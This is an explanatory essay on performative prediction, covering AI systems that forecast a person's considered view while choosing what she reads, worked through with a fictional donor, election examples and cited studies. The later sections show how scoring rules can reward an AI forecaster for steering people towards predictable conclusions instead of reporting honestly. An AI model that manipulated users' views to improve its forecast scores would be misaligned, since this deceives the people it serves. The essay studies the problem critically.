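# When an AI predicts what people would want on reflection and also shapes that reflection

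## How a forecast of someone's considered view can change that view

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems forecast what a person would conclude after thinking a question over, and also supply some of the facts, arguments and framing the person uses to think about it. The forecast can then help to bring about the conclusion it describes. Machine learning researchers call it performative prediction when publishing or using a forecast changes the outcome being forecast. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause activity that altered the result. The same problem arises when a system forecasts one person's considered view.

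Suppose Ana is deciding whether to give a tenth of her income to charity and plans to spend a month on the question. An AI system forecasts the probability that she will endorse giving at the end of the month, and it also chooses what she reads until then. Ana and her numbers are fictional, but using numbers makes it possible to check exactly when a forecast about her comes true and how it has affected her along the way.

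### What the system forecasts

The system tries to predict Ana's reflective preference, which is what she would want or endorse after thinking the matter over under stated conditions. The conclusion it expects her to reach is the predicted endpoint. A full statement of her reflective preference includes the conditions, as in "if Ana thought about this for a month, with these sources and these people to talk to, she would endorse giving". Changing the conditions may change what she would endorse. She could reach one conclusion after a month with a household budget and another after a month with reports from malaria wards, and there is no more reason to treat one than the other as what she wanted all along.

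Her present behaviour does not settle the matter either. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect evidence from psychology and economics that a person's preferences come in layers, from passing wants through practical goals to a sense of identity and abstract values, and that the layers can conflict. Ana may spend freely on restaurants and also think of herself as generous. Her bank statements show which layer has guided her spending so far, but not which would guide it after a month's thought. Preferences also shift with time alone. People plan to be patient while both options are far off, then change their minds as the earlier one approaches, so Ana might readily endorse a pledge that starts next year but balk at one that starts with this month's pay.

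Asking her directly has a different problem, because the question helps form her answer. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the corresponding death rate, and the preferences they express depend on whether they have to choose, rate or price the options. Kanwal and Tran conclude that eliciting a preference also influences it. They also report that making a choice changes later preferences most often when the initial preference was weak or uncertain, as it is for anyone who still needs a month to decide.

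A person's considered view may still be stable enough to forecast. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) assumes that people form preferences in new situations through reflection, and cites consumer research in which prompting people to weigh trade-offs made their stated preferences more stable. However, different prompts might have led them to different stable preferences.

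On one popular view in philosophy, what a person should value is whatever an idealized version of that person would value. In his 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith, who had leaned towards this view, argues that it suffers from circularity and indeterminacy and is ill suited to providing an authoritative standard. A more modest approach is to specify conditions that someone could actually arrange. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) describes "semi-ideal" conditions, in which a person has received all the relevant information available to humanity and has had enough time to deliberate, given how hard the question is. He does not assume that the person reasons well or draws the right conclusions, so one could put people in something close to these conditions and see what they decide without first agreeing on what is rational or good.

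### The forecast and the reading list

The system can influence Ana by telling her the forecast, and also by choosing her materials, which are the information, arguments, questions and framings she reflects on. Anyone or anything that supplies materials is a mediator, including a friend, a newspaper or a machine. The two kinds of influence need separate treatment because preventing one doesn't prevent the other. For example, a system that never shows Ana the forecast can still use it to choose what she reads.

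*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) provides evidence for the forecast route from experiments in which 1,305 people faced versions of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. In the main version, Box A held one dollar. Box B held three dollars if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take Box B alone, and nothing if it had predicted that the participant would take both. Participants chose without learning the prediction, and they knew their choice could not change the contents. Taking both boxes therefore always paid a dollar more than taking Box B alone. Yet 41 of 100 participants took only Box B, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel decided what went into it. The gap was wider in a larger study, at 42 to 45 percent compared with about 15 percent. The "AI system" in these experiments made no predictions, and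 participants had no information about its accuracy.

The experiment applies only partly to Ana. The money in Box B depended on the prediction, which gave participants a reason to think about the predictor, whereas Ana gains nothing by doing what the system expects. Participants also rarely explained their choice by saying that they preferred one option. So the experiment shows that a prediction can affect people's deliberation even when they do not know what was predicted, but it does not show how far a prediction would shift a considered value. Predictions made by humans can also have this effect. In short scenarios about a job interview, a data coupon and a freelance task, a human expert's prediction influenced people somewhat more than an AI's did.

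In a further study, Naito and Shirado had 201 people play five rounds with feedback, while the supposed AI repeated the same prediction to each participant in every round. Its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent. Part of that rise can be explained without any faith in the predictor, since anyone who keeps finding Box B empty has an ordinary reason to take both boxes. But the predictor itself had not improved, and an observer who saw only its record would have credited it with skill.

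The more familiar route is through the materials a person is given. Tarsney gives the example of a news channel that constantly reports real crimes by members of one group, which suggests a crime rate that the channel never states. A reading list on charity scandals or one on lives saved could likewise shape Ana's impression of charities, even if every sentence in it were true. Forecasting how such materials will affect a particular reader is hard, at least for the models that researchers have tried. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), four older language models predicted how much people's beliefs would change during a conversation with a chatbot. GPT-4o and DeepSeek predicted too little change, and Gemini and Llama predicted too much. The correlation between predicted and actual change was lowest, at 0.18 to 0.34, when the chatbot tailored its arguments to the person and had a benign aim,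 which is roughly the position of a well-meaning adviser to Ana.

### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) is the standard mathematical treatment and dates from 2020. It starts with a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank responds by charging a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Ordinary machine-learning theory doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the data come from the same source whichever model is in use.

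Write θ for the settings that determine what a model predicts, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that appears once someone deploys that model. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a single case z, for instance by squaring the gap between forecast and outcome. The performative risk of the model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

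The symbol θ appears twice on the right-hand side. A change of model changes the forecasts and also the outcomes that test them.

A model can therefore be judged by two standards. It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own use produces. A bank that deployed such a model, gathered fresh data and retrained would get the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk when each faces the data its own use would produce. Anyone with current data can check stability, but optimality is harder to certify because it depends on how the world would have responded to models that nobody deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, in which the data the model produces doesn't contradict it, although a better model may exist.

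Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two standards can lead to different forecasts. Suppose the coin would land heads with probability 0.7 if the forecast were 0.5, and every 0.1 added to the forecast raises the true chance by 0.02. The stable forecast is then 0.75, which equals the true chance once the forecast has had its effect. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is about 0.83, although heads then comes up only about 77 percent of the time. Overstating the chance makes the forecast less accurate, but it also makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, and here the second effect is larger. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term "steering" for improving a forecast's score by moving the outcome instead of by learning more about it.

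### Ana's reaction function

Ana's case is simpler than the bank's, where applicants may also rearrange their finances to suit the model. Her income and history stay as they were, and only her conclusion responds. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, use the term outcome performativity for cases like this. One rule is then enough to describe the response. A reaction function f gives, for each forecast p that the system announces, the probability f(p) that the outcome then has. Keep Ana's reading list fixed for the moment, and let

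f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p

If the system announces no forecast, the probability that Ana endorses giving is 0.3. This is different from announcing a forecast of zero. Since Ana will decide only once, it may help to picture a thousand people in her exact position, of whom 300 would endorse giving if they heard no forecast.

| Forecast announced to Ana | Probability that she then endorses giving | Forecast compared with result |
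|---|---|---|
| none | 0.30 | |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 too low |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.10 too low |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.05 too low |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | correct |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.10 too high |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 too high |

A system that has studied people who heard no forecast will predict 0.3. Announcing 0.3 raises the probability to 0.35, so the forecast is wrong. If the system then announces 0.35 to the next group of people like Ana, the probability rises to 0.375. Each correction halves the remaining distance to 0.4, which stays correct when announced because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Such a forecast is called self-consistent, or a fixed point. Ana has only one, because p = 0.2 + 0.5p has only one solution, but reaction functions of other shapes can have several.

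A forecast of 0.3 is correct if the system keeps it private, and a forecast of 0.4 is correct if the system announces it. The system cannot announce a correct forecast without changing Ana's view from the 0.3 she would have reached otherwise. She would still reach 0.3 only if the system announced 0.2, which would be a false forecast.

The stable forecast is 0.4, and the corrections that lead to it are a small-scale version of retraining. But a forecast of zero has a lower expected squared error, 0.20 rather than 0.24, because it reduces Ana's probability to 0.2.

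If a different reading list, more favourable to giving, adds 0.1 to Ana's probability at every forecast, then f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p and the self-consistent forecast becomes 0.6. The system could give her either list, announce the matching forecast and be right in either case, so an auditor could not tell from its accuracy whether it had favoured one conclusion.

### What researchers have measured

The figures 0.2 and 0.5 are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain. In a February 2026 survey, Kehrenberg and colleagues wrote that they knew of no work that had collected a distribution map, the full record of how data respond to each possible model, from actual deployments. Most experiments take an existing dataset and add an artificial rule for how people react. Outcome performativity is the easiest case to study, and a few studies of it use real data, but a single deployed model still shows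 how each kind of person responds to only one forecast. Tracing Ana's line would require giving different forecasts to otherwise similar people, and most of those forecasts would be wrong.

The basic framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same response, regardless of what came before. This is doubtful for someone reflecting over a month, since a forecast in the first week changes the person who hears the next one. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe "stateful" versions of the theory, in which the response depends on what came before. These seem to fit reflection better, though they require estimating more quantities.

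People also disagree about what to do about performativity once they have found it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works and uses two hospital examples. A model that predicts a patient's death may lead doctors to withdraw treatment, and the patient dies. A model that predicts readmission may lead to follow-up care, and the patient stays well. The paper describes two views distinguished by the philosopher Donal Khosrowi, who finds neither satisfactory. The appraisal view treats such effects as potentially useful, while the mitigation view would model people's responses and adjust for them. In the hospital, the appraisal view at least has an obvious outcome to aim for, since nearly everyone wants the patient to live. Ana's case has no such outcome, because she is spending the month deciding whether she should give.

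### Neutral endpoints, and influence that is not manipulation

One response is to ask for an endpoint that the system did not pick. An endpoint is neutral in this sense if it would be the same whichever forecasts and materials the system gave. Ana's is not neutral, because even with a single reading list her probability ranges from 0.2 to 0.7 depending on the announcement. It would be neutral if her reaction function were flat at 0.3 under every reading list the system could give her. In the notation of Perdomo and colleagues, D(θ) would then be constant, and the stable model and the optimal model would coincide.

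The definition is strict. Kanwal and Tran hold that systems which structure interaction are never neutral. They may be right, but how far a system departs from neutrality also matters. A slope of 0.01 instead of 0.5 would fail the definition, but hardly anyone would mind. Much also depends on what the system can do, since one that must give every reader the same fixed list has fewer ways to influence them.

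An influence can fail to be neutral without being manipulative. A friend who tells Ana that a charity she admires has published poor results may change her mind, but the friend has helped her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) groups most philosophical accounts of manipulation under bypassing reason, trickery and pressure. Each has trouble with some cases. Nagging and guilt trips are hardly hidden, which counts against the idea that manipulation must escape notice, and peer pressure need not involve any trick. But all of these accounts consider how an influence works, which Ana's reaction function doesn't show. She might move towards the forecast because she takes it as evidence, since a system that has seen many people like her may know something about where her own thinking leads. Or she might move because she dislikes falling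 short of what someone expects of her. Only the second looks like pressure, but the slope would be 0.5 in both cases.

Every reading list has a first item, so a designer can't avoid influencing Ana to some degree, but that does not justify choosing the item for its power to sway her. The encyclopedia entry answers a similar defence of "nudges", small deliberate changes in how choices are presented, with the example of a man on a packed subway car. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that does not excuse him when he uses the bumping as cover to push a rival for a job out of the closing door.

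Tarsney judges a statement by its effect on a person's choice rather than by how it produces that effect. On his account, a statement is manipulative if it tends to move someone's choice away from what she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, with all the available information and adequate time. Whether an announcement that raised Ana's probability of giving is manipulative therefore depends on whether she would endorse giving under those conditions. This test requires no guesses about a machine's intentions, and in principle it could be tried on people. But it assumes that those conditions yield one answer. Nobody can read everything relevant to charity in a month, so someone has to select and order the material. If the mediator does this, it may already have influenced the standard used to judge its influence.

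## A published forecast of how people will vote

Ana's reaction function had a self-consistent forecast, 0.4, but other people might react in ways that make any forecast wrong once it is announced. Social scientists argued for much of the twentieth century over whether a public forecast of human decisions can be right, and elections became a standard example. Voters read the polls before they vote, and the count then shows how far off the forecast was.

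Morgenstern thought that accurate public forecasts were impossible in general. His 1928 dissertation uses the example of Sherlock Holmes fleeing Moriarty by train. If Holmes travels to Dover, Moriarty will try to catch him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out too, which gives Holmes a reason to stay on to Dover, and so on without end. A pollster seems to face the same regress. Voters may change their votes when they hear the forecast, and if the pollster corrects the forecast for that change, they can react to the corrected version too.

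### The 1954 argument

Two papers published in 1954 argued that the regress can stop. Herbert Simon wrote about election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) wrote about social forecasts in general in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Grunberg and Modigliani assume that the forecaster can already predict correctly in private, and ask whether publishing the forecast makes it wrong. As Harel (2026) explains in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, they reason that anyone who can make a correct private forecast must know how people form expectations and act on them. Such a forecaster can also work out how people would react to a published forecast (their reaction function).

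The rest of the argument can be shown on a square graph. The horizontal axis gives the share of the vote that a pollster announces for a candidate, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis gives the share the candidate then receives. The two shares are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The voters' reaction function is an unbroken curve from the left edge of the square to the right. At the left edge the announced share is 0, and the real share can't be lower, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge the announced share is 1, and the real share can't be higher, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal. Because the curve is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the announced forecast is correct.

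Let g(p) = f(p) − p. Then g(0) is at least 0 and g(1) is at most 0. If f is continuous, so is g, and therefore g(p) = 0, meaning f(p) = p, for some p. This is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both papers use. The general theorem also covers several forecasts announced together, such as the vote shares of several parties.

A hypothetical election shows how a pollster could use the theorem. Suppose a candidate would get 52 percent of the vote if the pollster published either no forecast or a forecast of 50 percent. Some voters like to help an underdog, so each point the forecast is above 50 lowers the candidate's vote by 1.5 points, and each point below 50 raises it by the same amount. If the pollster publishes the private forecast of 52 percent, the candidate gets 49 percent and loses, but a published forecast of 50.8 percent turns out to be correct.

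To find 50.8, the pollster has to know how voters react to the forecast. If the same election were rerun with each result announced as the next forecast, the figures would go from 52 to 49, then 53.5, then 46.75, moving further from 50.8 every time. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) raises this as a general objection to the 1954 papers, arguing that a forecaster may never find the correct public forecast because doing so requires knowing the whole reaction function, including how far people believe the forecaster. In Ana's case, the self-consistent forecast depends on how much she believes it. Under her original function, f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, it is 0.4. If she gave the forecast half as much weight, so that f(p) = 0.25 + 0.25p, it would fall to about 0.33.

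### What continuity assumes about voters

Continuity means that a slightly different forecast leads to at most a slightly different result, so there can be no figure at which a block of voters suddenly switches. Harel reports Aubert's 1982 objection that vote shares can't vary continuously because voters come in whole numbers. In a town with ten voters, for example, only eleven results are possible, so a result of 62.4 percent can't occur. This matters little in a national election, where the gaps between possible results are tiny. It doesn't affect forecasts of a probability, because Ana's chance of endorsing giving can take any value from 0 to 1, even though she will either endorse it or not.

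Rounding is a more serious problem. Øfsti and Østerberg attacked Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem in *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), and Harel draws from their paper the point that pollsters publish rounded figures and voters think in them. If people react the same way to 49.6 and 50.4 but differently to 51, their reaction function moves in steps. Shops charge $39.99 instead of $40 because they expect a similar jump in how customers respond.

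Upward jumps are harmless, though, because a curve that starts above the diagonal and ends below it can miss it only by jumping downwards across it. If voters flock to a candidate whose forecast passes 50 percent, the curve jumps upwards, and at least one self-consistent forecast remains. If supporters instead stay at home because the forecast has put their candidate safely ahead, the curve can jump downwards across the diagonal, leaving no self-consistent forecast. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme example, which can be applied to Ana. Suppose she would certainly endorse giving if the forecast were below 0.5 and certainly refuse otherwise. Then no single forecast is self-consistent, and a system that kept correcting its forecast would alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely.

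Harel also doubts that forecasters can always know the reaction function. People sometimes react to a forecast by inventing something, as an engineer might invent a way to deflect an asteroid after hearing that it will hit the Earth. Ana could think of an argument that nobody had put to her. But Harel accepts that creativity would upset private forecasts too, so this objection denies Grunberg and Modigliani's starting assumption. People who set out to falsify a forecast are a separate problem, because they can choose their reaction to make the forecast wrong.

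Economists have also disagreed about how widely the result applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that even if it is otherwise well-behaved, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecast is based on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still argued that most self-defeating forecasts of social events have at least one correct alternative. The 1954 argument works for a single probability that responds smoothly to the forecast, as Ana's does.

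### Three correct forecasts for Ana

The theorem guarantees at least one crossing, but there can be several. Give Ana a second reaction function, with bends at 0.3 and 0.7:

- f(p) = 0.05 + 0.5p, for forecasts up to 0.3
- f(p) = 1.5p − 0.25, for forecasts from 0.3 to 0.7
- f(p) = 0.45 + 0.5p, for forecasts above 0.7

She now responds most strongly to forecasts near the middle, where a small change in the number may determine whether she thinks people like her usually endorse giving. On the graph, the curve rises gently, then steeply, then gently again, and it crosses the diagonal at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. All three forecasts are self-consistent, because of a thousand people in Ana's position, 100 would endorse giving after an announcement of 0.1, 500 after 0.5 and 900 after 0.9.

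Suppose the system announces a forecast to one group of people like Ana, observes how many endorse giving, and announces that figure to the next group.

| Starting forecast | Next three forecasts | Where the forecasts end up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05, 0.075, 0.0875 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.2, 0.15, 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.35, 0.275, 0.1875 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.65, 0.725, 0.8125 | 0.9 |
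| 1 | 0.95, 0.925, 0.9125 | 0.9 |

Forecasts that start below 0.5 settle at 0.1, and those that start above it settle at 0.9. A forecast of 0.5 is correct, but the system reaches it only by starting there. Forecasts that start near 0.5 move away slowly at first, but a small error in the opening forecast, such as 0.49 instead of 0.51, can determine whether a tenth or nine tenths of later readers endorse giving.

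If Ana would have a 0.3 chance of endorsing giving when she hears no forecast, then none of the three correct forecasts matches the view she would reach alone. A system that began with data from people who had heard no forecast would start at 0.3 and end at 0.1. Another system might start at 0.6 because its early data came from a more generous town, and it would end at 0.9. Both would end up very accurate, so we couldn't choose between them by accuracy alone.

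In Palacio-Vera's model, whether several crossings are possible depends on how people respond to what they expect others to do. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be jammed. "Trackers" do the same, like depositors in a bank run. Hermits make the curve slope downwards, and a continuous downward curve crosses the diagonal only once. Trackers make it slope upwards, which allows several crossings. When everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast can exist even where a correct private one does not, because the announcement gives people a shared expectation to act on.

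### When repeated re-forecasting settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove a condition under which retraining always settles on one answer. It uses three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data respond to the model: if two models differ by a distance d, the distributions they produce differ by at most εd. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the model's settings change. The strong convexity γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. If

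ε < γ/β

then retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Each round multiplies the gap between any two candidate models by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1.

For Ana, this reduces to a condition on the slope of f. The model has one setting, the forecast p, and the loss is the squared error (y − p)², where y is 1 if she endorses giving and 0 if she doesn't. The slope of this loss with respect to p is 2(p − y), which changes by 2 for each unit change in p or y, so β and γ both equal 2 and their ratio is 1. The sensitivity is the largest absolute slope of f. The forecast that best fits the data produced by announcing p is f(p), so retraining means announcing f(p) as the next forecast. Retraining is certain to settle on one answer if the absolute slope of f is always below 1.

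Ana's original function has a slope of 0.5 everywhere, so each correction halved the remaining distance to 0.4. Her second function fails the condition because its slope is 1.5 in the middle, which makes forecasts move away from 0.5. They still settle at 0.1 or 0.9, where the slope is 0.5. The underdog voters had a slope of −1.5, so the pollster's corrections overshot by more each time, even though there was only one correct forecast.

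Whether retraining settles also depends on how errors are scored. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the loss is linear in the model's parameter, so it has no upward curvature. Retraining then moves the parameter back and forth between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the outcome responds to the model, unless it starts exactly at the stable point.

### Finding a forecast without knowing the reaction

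A 1954 proof showed that a correct forecast exists but gave no efficient way to find one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) provides a method that works when the forecaster doesn't know the reaction function, even if that function has jumps. The method requires only that outcomes are bounded and that forecasts affect the outcome but not the other facts about a person.

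The standard of success is that nobody can tell the real outcomes from imitations. For each person, toss a coin weighted by the announced probability and record the result as an imitation outcome. The forecasts pass if no test in a chosen collection can distinguish the imitations from what people really did. For yes-or-no outcomes this amounts to requiring

|average of c(x, p)(y − p)| ≤ ε for every test c

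where x is what the system knows about the person and ε is now the permitted error. If the only test is a constant, the average forecast merely has to equal the average outcome, which is the guarantee that Perdomo finds in the 1954 papers. Richer tests check particular kinds of people, or the people who heard a particular forecast.

The method handles one person at a time. Before each forecast, the system weights its past errors, with the most weight on those from similar people and similar forecasts, and picks a forecast at which the weighted errors cancel out. If no forecast makes them cancel, it forecasts 0 or 1. After n people it has n forecasting rules, and it uses one at random for each new person. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many people. The earliest people receive badly fitted forecasts, which still influence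 them.

A system can get around the jumps by choosing its forecast at random. For the contrary Ana, it could announce 0.5 to half of the people like her and a number just below 0.5 to the rest. Everyone in the first half would refuse, and everyone in the second would endorse giving. Overall, half would endorse giving, as forecast. Any test that varies continuously with the forecast would have trouble distinguishing two numbers so close together. But no one in either half would have close to an even chance of endorsing giving after hearing the forecast.

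Perdomo's example shows that such forecasts can be as inaccurate as possible. In it, the chance of an event is 0.01 above the forecast when the forecast is at most 0.5, and 0.01 below when the forecast is higher. A forecaster that chooses randomly between 0.5 and a number just above it passes every continuous test to within any chosen error. Its average squared error is about 0.25, the worst available, because the event remains close to a coin toss. Always forecasting 0, or always forecasting 1, would reduce that error to 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster needs to both match outcomes and steer them.

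That advice suits a hospital trying to prevent heart disease better than it suits Ana. If her chance of endorsing giving followed the same rule, forecasts would be more accurate when they made her almost certain to refuse or to agree. Whether to reward a system for that kind of accuracy depends on how one scores forecasts. Perdomo also warns that a good record doesn't show that the forecaster had no influence, since forecasts can shape outcomes and still pass all of these tests.

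### People who adjust to a fixed prediction

In the arguments so far, the forecaster adjusts to people. In the 2026 experiments by Naito and Shirado, people could adjust to a predictor that never changed. Participants chose between taking Box B alone and taking both boxes, which always paid a dollar more. Across the two studies that compared a supposed AI predictor with a random device, the odds of taking Box B alone were 3.39 times as high with the AI.

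The second of these studies divided 601 people into four groups, which differed in whether the predictor was an AI or a random generator and whether people interacted with it first. In one group, GPT-4.1 held an eight-turn conversation with each person about a recent expensive purchase, luck and regret. Its instructions were to make them feel understood and predicted, and to end by claiming to know what they would choose, without saying which choice that was. The conversation made no detectable difference to how many people took only Box B.

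Participants guessed that the AI would be right about 62 or 63 percent of the time, which is below two thirds. Above two thirds, taking only Box B earns more on average for someone who treats their choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. People who took one box had about as much confidence in the AI as people who took both. Naito and Shirado infer that confidence in the predictor isn't enough to make people take one box, and that they must also see their choice as tied to what they expected themselves to do. Some participants were more like Palacio-Vera's hermits. One expected the AI to classify them as cautious, and took only Box B to do the opposite.

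A third study gave 303 people three imaginary situations with no money at stake. In one, a job candidate must choose whether to accept an interview at another firm. The first company has already decided whether to offer the candidate a job, based on a prediction of whether the candidate will interview elsewhere. Across the three situations, people made the choice equivalent to taking only Box B 10.6 percent of the time when there was no predictor, 26.7 percent when the predictor was an AI and 36.6 percent when it was a human expert.

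In Study 4, participants made the choice in five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. The AI always predicted Box B alone for 100 of the 201 participants and both boxes for the other 101. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent, and the rise came from the second group. By the last round, 30.6 percent of that group took Box B alone, so the prediction was right for 69.4 percent. In the first group it was right for about 49 percent, with no clear change over the rounds. Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58 percent throughout.

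The payoffs complicate the comparison. Taking both boxes paid more in both groups, but only the group that kept finding Box B empty moved towards doing so. The others may have been trying to match the prediction, or they may have been content with three dollars. The final 30.6 percent was twice the 15.3 percent seen with a random generator, which Naito and Shirado interpret as a lasting effect of the AI's predictions. But Study 4 had no random group, so that benchmark comes from the earlier study, in which people chose only once.

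None of the four studies provides a reaction function for a considered view. Three did not tell people the prediction before or during their choice, and the fourth compared two fixed yes-or-no predictions instead of a range of probabilities. The sessions with money at stake took about 15 minutes. Participants in all four studies were working out how to get a few dollars or a hypothetical benefit, rather than what they would endorse after time to think and read.

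## A forecaster rewarded for being right

The 1954 argument assumes that the forecaster wants the published forecast to be correct. Developers have to train an AI system to aim for that, usually by scoring its forecasts against what happened. The standard scoring rules work well when a forecast doesn't affect the outcome, but when it does, they can also reward the system for steering the outcome, either through the number it announces to Ana or through the reading it gives her.

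### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. One such rule is the squared error used earlier, (y − p)², where y is 1 if Ana endorses giving and 0 if she doesn't. Lower is better. If she endorses giving with probability q, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² measures how far the forecast p is from the true probability q. The term q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the outcome is, and it remains even if the forecaster knows q exactly. It is 0.25 when q is 0.5 and falls to zero when q is 0 or 1.

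A forecaster who can't change q can reduce only the gap between p and q, so they do best by reporting q. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they actually believe. The logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, is also strictly proper. Developers use a version of it to train language models to predict text.

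Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked what happens to these rules when q depends on p. They had in mind "oracle AI", a proposed system that answers questions and pursues no goals of its own. Their forecaster knows the reaction function and chooses the report with the best expected score. They count a report as honest if it is self-consistent, meaning that it matches what the forecaster believes after making it.

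### The best-scoring forecast for Ana

Ana's probability of endorsing giving is now f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, so f(p) replaces q in the formula:

expected loss = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)) = 0.2 + 0.1p

| Forecast announced | Ana's probability | Loss from the gap | Loss from uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
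| 1 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The loss rises steadily with the forecast, so a forecast of 0 scores best. That forecast is wrong, since 200 of a thousand people like Ana would endorse giving after hearing it. Lowering the forecast from the correct value, 0.4, to 0 adds 0.04 to the loss because the forecast becomes wrong, but subtracts 0.08 because Ana becomes easier to predict.

With the reading list more favourable to giving, her reaction function is 0.3 + 0.5p. The expected loss is then 0.3 − 0.1p, so the best-scoring report is 1, although her true probability after that report would be 0.8. The change of reading moves the self-consistent forecast only from 0.4 to 0.6, but it moves the best-scoring report from 0 to 1.

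The distortion is smaller when the forecast has less influence. If Ana gave it half as much weight, so that f(p) = 0.25 + 0.25p, the best-scoring report would be 0.25 and her true probability would be 0.3125. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for squared error and a yes-or-no question, the gap between the best-scoring report and the true probability is at most the slope of f times the report's distance from one half. Here the limit is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, which equals the error. With a slope of 0.2, the forecast could still be wrong by ten percentage points.

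Oesterheld and colleagues show that for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error, there are reaction functions with exactly one self-consistent forecast where some other forecast scores better. If the reaction function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it is one of the extreme forecasts.

For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows a limit on the slope of f can choose a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring report as close to the truth as they like. But mistakes then matter enormously more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two thirds and a few cents when it is near one half. With three or more possible outcomes, such as giving, refusing and putting off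 the decision, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

A forecaster that had to give self-consistent forecasts would still gain from choosing among them. Ana's second reaction function had three self-consistent forecasts, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, with expected losses of 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09. In general, the self-consistent forecast with the best expected score under a strictly proper rule is either the lowest or the highest. A forecaster scored by squared error would therefore never choose 0.5, the only correct forecast that leaves people like Ana evenly divided.

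### When the only correct forecast scores worst

Repeated retraining can avoid false reports. It settles on a stable forecast when the reaction to the forecast is mild enough, and for Ana a stable forecast is self-consistent. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any available model, even when the loss function is well behaved.

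The example has one parameter θ, and the outcome z equals εθ, so ε measures how strongly the outcome follows the model. The loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ², which makes the performative risk (γ/2 − εβ)θ². Retraining leads to the stable model, θ = 0, whenever ε is below γ/β. But if ε is above γ/(2β), then γ/2 − εβ is negative and every other model has a lower risk than the stable one. The difference in risk between the stable model and the best permitted model grows without limit as the range of permitted models widens.

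The same thing can happen with Ana. For squared error γ/β is 1, so the relevant slopes are between 0.5 and 1. Suppose she reacts slightly more strongly than before, with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. Retraining always settles on 0.5, the only self-consistent forecast. The expected loss is 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p), which is lowest when the system announces 0 or 1 and highest when it announces 0.5, so the only correct forecast gets the worst score. Ana's original slope of 0.5 is on the boundary of this range, which is why her expected loss was a straight line.

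Miller and colleagues conclude that developers should anticipate the response to their models instead of relying on retraining. One of their methods first estimates how the data change with the model, then picks the model with the lowest resulting loss. This suits a firm that needs small errors. Applied to Ana, it would mean learning how she responds to each possible forecast and announcing the one that makes her most predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer stable forecasts because they are honest and because nothing in the procedure selects among them for a purpose. A forecast Ana can believe is more useful to her than a low average error, so stability is the better standard for her case.

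### Choosing the reading list for its score

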